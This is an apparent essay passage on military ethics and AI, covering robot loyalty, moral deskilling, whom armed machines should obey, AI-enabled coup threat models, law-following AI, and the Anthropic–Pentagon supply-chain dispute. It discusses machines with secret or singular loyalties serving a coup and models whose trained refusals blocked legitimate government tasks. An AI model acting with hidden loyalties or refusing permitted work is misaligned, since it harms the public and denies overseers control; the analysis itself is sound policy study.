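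In an earlier paper, *A Question of Loyalty*, Kaurin argues against using an impartial moral rule to settle such conflicts. She claims that loyalty gets its force from particular shared histories, and that without them nothing about it is distinctive. In her view, My Lai happened because Calley was insensitive to what he was about to order, not because he misapplied a principle. But Thompson had no shared history with the villagers. He may have been loyal to a professional norm, as she later suggested, yet that norm deserves loyalty largely because it protects people whoever they are. Loyalty helps explain why soldiers make great sacrifices for each other, but it is a much poorer guide to what they are morally permitted to do to everyone else.

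### Whether a machine can be loyal

Kaurin discusses several accounts of loyalty. The legal scholar George Fletcher holds that it grows out of a shared history and includes recognising a duty, at minimum the duty not to betray. The philosopher Josiah Royce sees loyalty as willing, thorough and sustained devotion to a cause. Michael Wheeler, whose account Kaurin prefers for the military, thinks lasting loyalty comes from trusting someone who has integrity, while loyalty based on fear disappears once the fear does.

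On these accounts, a loyal soldier is attached to particular people or a cause, will make sacrifices for them, and could have let them down. Dan Maurer, a US Army lawyer and former platoon leader, imagines a machine that lets us ask how much of this matters. His *Does K-2SO Deserve a Medal?* (2017) describes J.O.E., a droid in an infantry squad. J.O.E. carries the squad's ammunition and medical supplies, stands guard at night, translates, sits with the soldiers while they eat and can tell a dirty joke. It cannot disobey its programming, desert, pretend to be ill or quit, and it cannot feel pain, fear or pride.

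J.O.E. shares a history with the squad in one sense, because it was there and recorded everything. But it gives up nothing it cares about when it walks into gunfire, and it never had the option of staying behind. In Kaurin's terms it is obedient, though it lacks the fear or self-interest that usually makes people obey.

One could reply that reliably supporting a group is enough to count as loyalty. Soldiers cannot inspect each other's motives, so they judge a comrade's loyalty by what he does, and a wounded man mainly wants somebody or something to come for him. Maurer has some sympathy with this view. He compares a real wilderness with the one at Disney's Animal Kingdom and suggests that for practical purposes it hardly matters which is real, though he adds that what is practical is not always moral. One could also reply that loyalty does not require being able to betray, since some people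 are so devoted to their friends that they could never betray them, and nobody thinks them less loyal for it.

The reply works as long as circumstances stay the same. If the enemy captures a loyal soldier, he may have to work for them, but he does not start wishing them well. If the enemy captures J.O.E. and replaces its software, it will carry their ammunition and guard their camp just as reliably. Its support always depended on its instructions, and the squad was only the group those instructions named. People who could never betray their friends are different, because what rules out betrayal is their own concern for those friends. (Whose instructions an armed machine ought to follow is a political question as well as a technical one.)

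J.O.E. also could not have done what Thompson did. Developers could program a droid to refuse to fire on unarmed villagers, and this would be worth doing, but it would refuse only in the cases they had described. Thompson had to recognise for himself that his own side was committing the crime. "Reliable" is therefore a better word than "loyal" for planning a patrol, because it prompts soldiers to ask under what conditions the machine will keep supporting them.

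### Medals, and risking a life for a machine

Maurer asks whether soldiers should honour a droid that saved them, and whether they should risk their lives to save it. He thinks the answers depend on whether soldiers' duties to a comrade come from who the comrade is or from what the comrade does. He cites the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who made the capacity to suffer the test for moral consideration. By that test, J.O.E. is entitled to none. Maurer also suggests that Immanuel Kant's ethics might count the droid as a rational actor to which soldiers have duties. This seems doubtful, because Kant reserves respect for beings that can set their own ends, and J.O.E. cannot. Maurer leaves the questions open.

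An army awards a medal to thank the person who receives it and to show other soldiers what it admires. When the US Army gave Thompson the Soldier's Medal in 1998, thirty years after My Lai, it honoured a choice he could easily have avoided making. J.O.E. cannot appreciate thanks, and changing how the other droids behave would take a software update rather than an example. The squad might still want a ceremony for the soldiers' own sake, which would do little harm as long as nobody used it to avoid thanking the engineers or soldiers involved.

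Risking a life for a machine is much more serious. Maurer points out that the army's creed, "I will never leave a fallen comrade", is about loyalty to the group and leaves out what makes a comrade worth saving. A soldier trained to act on it without thinking might run into the open for a droid that has served beside him for months. That may be justified if the droid is carrying the only medical kit or a wounded man, because the soldier is taking the risk for other people. If it is carrying nothing that anybody needs, he is risking his life for something that cannot suffer and that the army can replace. An army that fields such machines should tell its soldiers plainly that the creed does not cover the machines.

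### What bomb-disposal crews said about their robots

J.O.E. does not exist, but soldiers have worked closely with simpler robots for years. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American military bomb-disposal personnel about their robots. Operators steered these tracked machines remotely to inspect or dismantle explosives. The robots looked nothing like people or animals.

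All 23 participants in the study defined a robot as a tool or a machine, yet many talked about their own robots in other ways. One crew, which slept in its truck five or six nights a week, named its robot Danielle so that the youngest member would have "a woman to cuddle with at night". After Danielle was blown up, the crew voted on a name for the replacement. A sergeant called Brady in the study coaxed a robot named Elly with "C'mon honey" while it pulled explosives apart. Others saw the robot as an extension of themselves, and some said they could tell who was operating a robot from the way it moved.

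Losing a robot produced mixed feelings. Jed, a senior sailor, was angry that somebody had blown it up and that he was one step closer to having to get out of the truck himself. He was also a little melancholy about a robot that had "given its life to save you", and glad that it was the robot and not his team. "Poor little fella," he added. Ben, an airman, felt "a sense of loss", though nowhere near what he would feel if a friend were wounded. When one of Ben's friends lost a robot, somebody put up a sign at the base, written as if from the robot, asking the friend why he had killed it. Armstrong reports in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* that some crews told Carpenter they had held funerals. But Aaron, a soldier, said that if his team felt anything towards its robot, it was anger and frustration, because the robot kept losing its signal and sometimes spun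 in circles.

Carpenter calls this mixture of attitudes the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma". The robots could not return the crews' affection, and the crews knew that much of it was a joke.

### When attachment is dangerous

The interviewees said that danger to a robot did not affect their decisions. One explained, "The reason why we're using robots is because they're expendable." Brady was less definite. He would always send the robot rather than a person, but he admitted some reluctance, for practical rather than sentimental reasons. After four months with one robot he knew its quirks, and if it blew up he would have to learn a new one.

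This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Carpenter acknowledges that her sample was small, and the interviewees were describing their own past decisions. In the experiment by Tossell and colleagues, cadets took moral advice from a robot while saying they distrusted it, so people may not notice what influences them. Carpenter remains worried. She told Armstrong that emotional attachment "will affect your decision-making" and that she did not want anyone to hesitate before using a robot. In ISPR's *Our evolving relationships with robots* she asks at what point attachment becomes a distraction, even for a split second. Her interviews neither confirm nor rule out that fear. A better test would measure how long operators wait before sending a robot into danger, comparing robots they have named and used for months with identical ones they have only trained on.

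People also take risks for machines they feel no affection for. Bomb-disposal crews told Carpenter that somebody might have to walk out and retrieve a robot that got stuck or lost its connection. The New Voice of Ukraine reported that in October 2026 a Ukrainian civilian risked their life to clear an obstacle from the path of a National Guard ground robot (*Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone*, 2026). Nothing suggests that the civilian was fond of the robot, and they more likely wanted to help the troops who depended on it. Better radios and more spare robots would probably prevent more of these risks than telling soldiers not to name their machines.

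Attachment has benefits too. Wade, a National Guard sergeant, looked after his robot Fido as carefully as he looked after his team, keeping it clean and its batteries charged, because if it failed he would have to approach the bomb himself. Operators who know a robot well know what it cannot do, which helps them judge how far to trust it. For crews living in a truck, the jokes kept up morale. For bomb-disposal robots, these benefits seem to outweigh a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated.

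Loyalty to a machine could do more harm if the machine is armed and chooses its own targets. Soldiers sometimes excuse or hide what their comrades have done out of loyalty. A crew that felt the same way about its drone might explain away a wrongful attack instead of reporting it, much as the Air Force pilots interviewed about AI teammates expected to make allowances for a machine that was still learning. Crews have every reason to notice a bomb-disposal robot's mistakes, which mostly endanger the crew themselves, but an armed machine's mistakes may kill people the crew never sees.

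### Losing moral skill

Even if no soldier ever grew fond of a machine, working with machines might change soldiers' character. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* that it could cause "moral deskilling". She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practice. Someone becomes honest by repeatedly telling the truth, and in time learns whom to tell, when and how. A soldier likewise learns restraint by repeatedly deciding whether to use force. If machines make those decisions, soldiers get less practice and may eventually lose the ability to make them well.

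Letting a supervisor veto an attack would not solve this. The supervisor may have a fraction of a second to decide and may be watching dozens or hundreds of machines, which leaves no time to think about any one target. Vallor also asks how such supervisors would become qualified. Overruling a decision competently normally requires experience of making similar decisions, and automation removes that experience. The first supervisors might have gained it in ordinary combat, but their successors would not.

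This is Vallor's most persuasive point, because it matters even to someone who cares only about results. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked the technical equivalent of this expertise and had little basis for doubting their screens. Vallor also claims that moral skill is valuable in itself, as a craftsman's skill is, so losing it would be regrettable even if machines spared more civilians than soldiers do. That may be true, but it would be hard to tell a bereaved family that the army had used a less accurate method so that its soldiers could practise. Vallor accepts that any reduction in civilian deaths must count in the assessment.

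Vallor says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, but she offers no measurements. Computers have taken over dull tasks in many offices and left people with more demanding ones. Something similar could happen in armies if software highlighted morally important features of a battlefield, or showed soldiers how their past decisions compared with the standards they were meant to meet. Vallor doubts that simulators can carry enough moral weight to produce real virtue, or that ethics textbooks can produce it in programmers. She would prefer to automate only decisions that people consistently make very badly, and leave soldiers plenty of others to learn from.

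### Martial virtue at a distance

Sparrow (2013), in *War without virtue?*, raises a related worry about drones that people fly from another continent. He sets autonomous weapons aside, but his argument applies to them at least as strongly, since their crews may have even less to do with the fighting. He considers four virtues that armies have traditionally wanted in soldiers. Andrew Rebera of Belgium's Royal Military Academy and Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology reply to him on each in *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025).

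| Virtue | Sparrow's worry about remote pilots | Rebera and Wood's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Courage | They are in no physical danger, so they have no fear of death to overcome. | Soldiers often fear disgrace or failing their comrades more than death, and remote pilots can fear these too. |
| Loyalty | They take no risks for comrades, whom they may never meet. | They can protect comrades from far away, and armies already teach loyalty to distant things such as the state. |
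| Honour | Killing people who cannot shoot back seems dishonourable, and pilots never meet the enemies or civilians whose respect might matter to them. | Soldiers may fire on enemies who are running away and cannot shoot back at that moment. |
| Mercy | A screen may not convey enough of a person to arouse compassion, and pilots often only carry out other people's decisions. | Ukrainian drone pilots have felt compassion for an enemy and spared him. |

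The disagreement about loyalty is partly about what counts as a sacrifice. Sparrow thinks loyalty requires a willingness to bear risks and make sacrifices, and that long hours at a console do not distinguish a pilot from a hard-working civilian. But he accepts that a pilot who refuses an unlawful order may go to prison. That is a sacrifice, and a pilot who makes it to uphold the profession's standards shows the same kind of loyalty as Thompson did. Sparrow can fairly say that this is not the loyalty that makes a soldier run through gunfire for a friend. He expects armies to keep needing soldiers who will do that, because drones cannot occupy territory, and he fears that a force used to fighting without risk will stop producing such soldiers.

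The evidence on mercy is a case from 2023, when Ukrainian pilots used drones to hunt a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches until he raised his hands and begged for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated to kill him. Officers of the 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred and ordered them to take him prisoner, and the pilots used a drone to guide him to the Ukrainian lines. The pilot who had found him said that although Anitin was an enemy, "I still felt sorry for him."

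Rebera and Wood are right that this counts against the strongest form of Sparrow's claim. The pilot did feel compassion through a screen, and other officers' involvement led to mercy rather than preventing it. But the case proves less than they suggest. Sparrow defines mercy as sparing someone whom one would be justified in killing, and once Anitin had clearly surrendered, killing him would have been a crime. Only the pilots' doubts about his sincerity left any room for mercy beyond what the law required. It is also a single case, and nobody has counted how often pilots in the same position fired. As Rebera and Wood point out, many Ukrainian pilots work close to the front and are in great danger. They are therefore not the safe, distant operators Sparrow had in mind.

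Rebera and Wood conclude that distance changes military virtue only modestly. Pilots who are safe and rested can think more carefully than soldiers under fire, so armies should hold them to a higher standard. This is compatible with Vallor's picture of a supervisor with a fraction of a second to decide, because the two accounts describe different jobs. Someone flying one drone over one trench may have time to think about the man in it, but someone overseeing a hundred drones does not.

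If Anitin had met the drones tested near Bakhmut instead, nobody would have seen him raise his hands, because the crew had no video feed by then. Thompson could intervene at My Lai because he could see what was happening and land. A crew with no link to its drones can't see what is happening or step in. Crew members who are loyal to the rule that protects civilians and surrendering soldiers have to act on that loyalty before the launch, by finding out who is likely to be in the area or by refusing to send the drones.

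## Whom an armed machine should obey

Soldiers can refuse an order, as some did in South Korea. On the evening of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to seize the opposition-controlled National Assembly. Legislators and other citizens blocked their way, and one legislator grabbed the barrel of a soldier's rifle and shouted "Shame on you!" Prosecutors say Yoon had ordered the military to break in and open fire if necessary. Instead, some special forces soldiers withdrew and bowed to the legislators in apology, according to Parsons's *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* (2025). That night 190 legislators voted to end martial law.

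Graham Parsons, a philosopher at Vassar College, points out that the soldiers' legal position was unclear. Soldiers have to obey orders unless they are clearly illegal, and a South Korean president may declare martial law in some circumstances. Yoon's declaration did not meet all the requirements, but an ordinary soldier could not have known that that night. Parsons thinks the soldiers had a duty to refuse anyway, because the president was using the army to get rid of his political opponents. If Yoon had sent machines, the result would have depended on whom their designers built them to obey.

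### Four possible allegiances

An army could design an armed machine to obey whoever gives it an order, the chain of command, the law, or limits that its maker has set. Each design would respond differently to an order to seize a parliament:

| The machine obeys | Response to the order | How the arrangement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever gives the order | Seizes the parliament | A hacker, a thief or a rebellious captain can use the machine as easily as its owner can. |
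| The chain of command | Refuses a captain who acts alone, but obeys if the order comes from the top | It gives no protection against the people at the top. |
| The law | Refuses if it classifies the order as unlawful | The law may be unclear, the commander may supply false facts, and the machine may refuse lawful orders too. |
| Limits set by its maker | Refuses only if the maker trained it to refuse such orders | A company that nobody elected makes the decision, and may rule out lawful actions while overlooking unlawful ones. |

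A machine that obeys the chain of command is much safer than one that obeys anybody. It would check that an order came from someone with the authority to give it, so a colonel plotting against an elected government could not use it. But a machine that checked only the source of an order would have obeyed in Seoul, where the elected president gave the order and at least three generals appear to have helped plan the operation.

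An AI system has singular loyalty if it would obey one person or small group regardless of what the law or the wider institution requires. Obedience to the chain of command can become singular loyalty. If an order from the top overrides every officer's objection and all legal advice, the machine in practice serves the person at the top.

A company can limit the use of its machines in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can train a machine to refuse certain tasks, or it can sell the machine under a contract that forbids the customer to use it for them. The contract does not make the machine refuse anything, so a customer who breaks it still has a working weapon. If the company finds out, it can only complain or sue.

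Designers can combine these arrangements. A machine could check that an order came through the proper chain of command and then check whether it was lawful. It would still need a rule for orders that pass one check but fail the other, which are the hardest cases.

### Coups without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators depend on other people to fight and govern for them. Anyone who wants to seize power by force has to persuade soldiers to take part. In established democracies, most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so coups there are rare. Machines loyal to a single person would not need persuading. That person could use them to stage a coup without any human support, and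 could later replace any allies who had helped.

A simple calculation shows how much the need for cooperation can protect against a coup. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers to obey, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. With 50 officers, it is about 0.5 per cent. If the plotter instead uses machines that all run the same software, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the software will refuse, the chance that all of them obey is 90 per cent, however many machines there are.

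The calculation somewhat overstates how likely people are to refuse. Officers watch one another, and one who expects the others to obey may obey too. A plotter can also choose units that seem likely to cooperate, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest of the army did not intervene. But a plotter can misjudge human units, as Yoon may have done.

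Armies would presumably examine machines like these carefully before buying them, but the three researchers give several reasons why that might not be enough. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that machines obey his orders looks legitimate. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about what the law requires. And an army that fears losing a war may deploy machines before anyone has settled the question. In one of their scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which comes first, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations.

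Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write about AI that surpasses leading human experts and controls robots able to replace soldiers across much of an army. No such army exists yet. The drones that flew over Zaporizhzhia could kill people, but they could not occupy a parliament or govern a country afterwards. The argument still bears on present decisions, because once an army depends on machines that obey one office, the person in that office has every reason to keep the arrangement.

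A machine could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, such as an executive of the company that developed it. Forethought recommends independent audits to look for this. Buying from several suppliers would help too, because one supplier's hidden loyalty would affect only part of the force. It would also restore some of the independence that is lost when 20 copies of one program replace 20 officers. Forethought also suggests that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

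### Machines that follow the law

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues made the best-known proposal for a different allegiance in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. The agents would have to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse to break them for anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen" that would do illegal things a human employee might refuse to do for the same employer.

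O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. Engineers would then not have to translate laws into computer code, which earlier writers often assumed was necessary but which works badly for terms like "reasonable" or "excessive". O'Keefe and colleagues would also have the law impose duties directly on AI agents, to give designers and courts a standard for judging an agent's conduct. This need not involve giving the agents rights or treating them as people, and it would not make them appropriate to blame.

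Parsons says the military in Seoul had no time for a legal review of the martial law declaration. A law-following machine could have read the South Korean constitution in seconds, which might have given it an advantage over the soldiers. The constitution requires the president to end martial law if a majority of the National Assembly votes to lift it. Keeping legislators from voting would defeat that provision, so the machine could have had good grounds to refuse an order to do so, even if the declaration itself had looked valid.

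Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* supports the proposal but leaves open which laws the machines must follow, in what settings, and how they should judge whether an action is likely to break one. A more modest alternative is to require only that government AI never help to undermine the constitutional order. For autonomous weapons, the article suggests limits on how much force one person can command, approval by several people for some uses, and software that disables a weapon outside a permitted area. It says legislators should write the rules, because in the United States only a Defense Department directive governs these weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

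That article also cites South Korea as evidence that commanders' refusals probably prevented something worse. That seems plausible, although the crowd facing the soldiers and the legislators' quick vote may also have helped. One case cannot show how often soldiers would refuse.

### Unclear law, wrongful refusals and civilian control

A machine that follows the law needs an interpretation of it, and in a constitutional crisis people disagree about that interpretation. If the machine accepts whatever the government's lawyers say, it will obey a president whose lawyers approve a coup, which amounts to following the chain of command. If it relies on its own reading, its developers have given it a power that normally belongs to courts. A workable rule would be to follow any relevant court rulings and otherwise refuse only clearly illegal orders. But as Parsons points out, the orders in Seoul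 did not seem patently illegal to the people who received them. A machine that applied the ordinary soldier's standard might have obeyed them, unless its designers had also given it a specific rule about legislatures.

The facts can be as uncertain as the law. A commander could tell the machine that armed terrorists had taken over the parliament, and an assault might be lawful if that were true. The soldiers in Seoul could see for themselves that the people in front of them were unarmed. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that leaders could use AI to construct justifications that other AI systems would accept. Legal training would do little good if the machine's only information about the situation came from the person giving the order.

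Wrongful refusals are a more ordinary danger. Suppose a fleet receives 10,000 orders, five of them unlawful, and refuses 90 per cent of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones. It will refuse four or five unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones, so only about one refusal in 23 will be justified. Some of the wrongful refusals could get soldiers killed. A commander who had been through this would want to switch off the legal check, much as crews learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

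The figures are invented, but they suggest that a short list of forbidden acts would work better than a general instruction to assess every order. Orders to attack a legislature or arrest judges are rare and hardly ever lawful, so nearly every refusal would be right, and the rule would almost never interfere with combat. Designers would have to describe the acts carefully, because a rule against using force on the country's own territory, for example, would have disabled Ukraine's drones for most of the war. Forethought also raises the problem of excessive refusals and prefers safeguards that do not significantly reduce a country's military strength, because protecting democracy is of little use if the country loses to a foreign enemy.

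A short list would leave out most war crimes, because they depend on who is in a building or how much harm an attack will do. Machines could still hold fire in some of these cases, for example when their own sensors detect a white flag. For the rest, the officers who give the orders would remain the main safeguard.

Loss of civilian control is the most serious objection in principle. Armies in democracies obey elected leaders partly because letting soldiers decide which policies deserve obedience has often led to military rule. Kori Schake and Jason Smith made a similar objection to Parsons's argument that soldiers must sometimes disobey. Parsons admits that people could misuse the permission to disobey, with potentially catastrophic results. But he limits it to passive refusal, and says that soldiers who disobey must accept punishment and not otherwise interfere with civilian authority.

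A machine can meet the first of these conditions more reliably than a soldier can. Engineers can build it to stop and do nothing else when it refuses an order, so that it never arrests the president who gave the order. It cannot meet the condition about punishment, which tests people's sincerity and deters them from disobeying casually. If one sergeant wrongly refuses, someone else can do the job, but a whole fleet running the same software may refuse at once.

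Whoever writes the rules for refusal therefore gains a good deal of power over the army. If a general or a company writes them in private, civilian control suffers. But if a legislature writes and publishes them, a machine that refuses an order is carrying out a decision that elected civilians made in advance, which does not seem to reduce civilian control overall. The rules do limit the head of government's control, as constitutions also do.

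### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of whether a maker may set limits reached the American courts. The American AI company Anthropic makes language models called Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Claude is not a weapon, but the judges who later ruled for the government noted that someone could deploy it to identify a target, decide that the target met the criteria for an attack and launch the strike.

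*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

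On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every AI contract. Anthropic's relations with the department also suffered because one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Officials said the question made them worry that the company might stop its software from working. Amodei told them that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

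Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that somebody might sabotage or tamper with. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

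Amodei refused on the 26th, saying that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of the 4th, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the case against Anthropic, told Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email about draft contract language.

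Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes that have to be challenged in different courts. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures that month. In April, when the United States was at war with Iran, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed military needs against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

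### Two rulings under two statutes

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism of the government, without first giving it a fair chance to respond. The statute in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. She relied heavily on how the company delivers Claude. Anthropic hands over a finished model and afterwards cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what the military asks it. To change a model, the company has to train a new one, which the department and cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government had warned of hidden access but largely abandoned that argument.

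On 25 September the D.C. Circuit decided the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), for the government by two votes to one. The statute in that case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for seeing such a risk, since Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his answer to the company's claim of good intentions, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

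The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both courts can be right about "adversary" and "any person". They disagree about why the government acted. Lin saw retaliation for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit saw a reaction to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Lin's evidence of retaliation is strong, particularly the threat to compel a supposedly dangerous company to supply its product and Michael's email the day after the designation.

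Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means acting deceptively to subvert a product. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He notes that the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains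 in force until the full court acts.

### Who may limit a deployed model

The government's main argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but not the head of a company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. For example, Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two limits, but the military would have to call the company in real time to get one. If his account is accurate, the arrangement would have been bad for any operation that could not wait for a phone call.

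The government also argues that models are unpredictable, since officials cannot learn everything a model will refuse to do by inspecting it. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing a delivered model helps, but the military will want newer versions, and Anthropic trains those too. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber."

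Anthropic answers that it never claimed a say over military operations. It set two limits because of what it knew about its model's failures, told the government about them in advance, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. An aircraft manufacturer can likewise state a maximum safe speed without taking command of the air force. The comparison fits the limit on autonomous weapons well, because Anthropic based that limit on reliability, but it fits the limit on surveillance less well, because that limit also reflected the company's judgement about what a democracy should permit.

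One of the refusals that troubled the D.C. Circuit, which the government's briefs in California repeatedly cited, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The models Anthropic supplies for national security have fewer restrictions. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract, so the company had no technical means of enforcing them and might never have known if the Pentagon had broken the contract.

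Both sides accept that the government can buy its AI from somebody else. That seems the right answer to most disagreements about a supplier's limits, since the company can refuse without stopping the government from going elsewhere. The supply-chain label went further. Other companies can now see what might happen if they state limits of their own, which gives them a reason to agree to whatever the Pentagon asks. Anthropic makes the same argument in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

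The government is right to argue, on democratic grounds, that a company should not have the final say on how an army fights. But that argument supports lawful control by elected institutions, and "all lawful uses" leaves open who decides what is lawful. If the department decides for itself, the clause does little to restrain department leaders who break the law. Anthropic's contractual limits would not have restrained them much either, because a model restricted only by contract will still do what its user asks.

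### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending, Trump signed a directive on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Companies also may not "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

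The clause clearly rules out a remote "kill switch". Lin found that Anthropic had none, so if the clause covers only that, the company already complied. It is less clear whether the clause also covers a refusal that the maker trained into the model before delivery. Such training arguably prevents certain uses. But one could also argue that the company no longer has any capability to prevent them once it has handed the model over, and that a refusal the government knew about when it bought the model is just part of the product. It is also unclear whether the clause covers contractual limits, since they prevent a use only if the customer respects them.

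Under Section 3(b), agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House. A company that is unsure whether its trained refusals count as such conduct therefore has a strong incentive to remove them.

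The memorandum also requires AI systems to operate "in accordance with applicable laws", bars agencies from using them for unlawful surveillance, and keeps commanders accountable for compliance. Section 6(e) defines the chain of command as the people through whom authority flows "to accomplish a lawful objective". Someone could argue from this definition that an order to seize Congress does not come through the chain of command, and that a machine should refuse it. But the memorandum contains no instruction to build machines that refuse unlawful orders, and it creates no right enforceable in court.

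Section 2(c) has a mixed effect on the risk of coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear coups by company executives as well as heads of state, and the section guards against an executive disabling or secretly modifying an army's machines. But they also want developers to write rules against assisting coups into their models and government contracts, and a broad reading of the section could discourage both. On that reading, it would protect the president from the company but remove one of the few obstacles to a president who wanted to misuse the machines.

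Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, concludes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum does not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress may set the limits. He thinks the authority belongs with Congress. A statute could require military machines to refuse a short list of orders, whoever gives them, and could protect suppliers from losing their contracts for building in those refusals. A president could not revoke the statute by signing another memorandum.

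## Designs meant to keep a person responsible

Congress could list orders that military machines must refuse, but an attack can go wrong even when the order is lawful. To prevent that, someone must understand what the machine will do after launch and be able to influence it. Diplomats and campaigners call this "meaningful human control", meaning control that lets investigators trace an outcome to a person who understood the system and could have prevented that outcome. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several ways to build such control into weapons and the armies that use them.

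### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out that policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" meant, though governments were already endorsing the phrase. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is really their own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help someone fails the first condition, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a weapon as part of the way people make and carry out decisions, and adapted both conditions to it.

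The first is tracking, which means that the weapon must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, it would have to detect whether there were children at the target. A system that has been right so far may still fail this requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies without a mistake, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background and would have called any husky in the snow a wolf.

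The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the weapon to be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. This person can act well before the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving.

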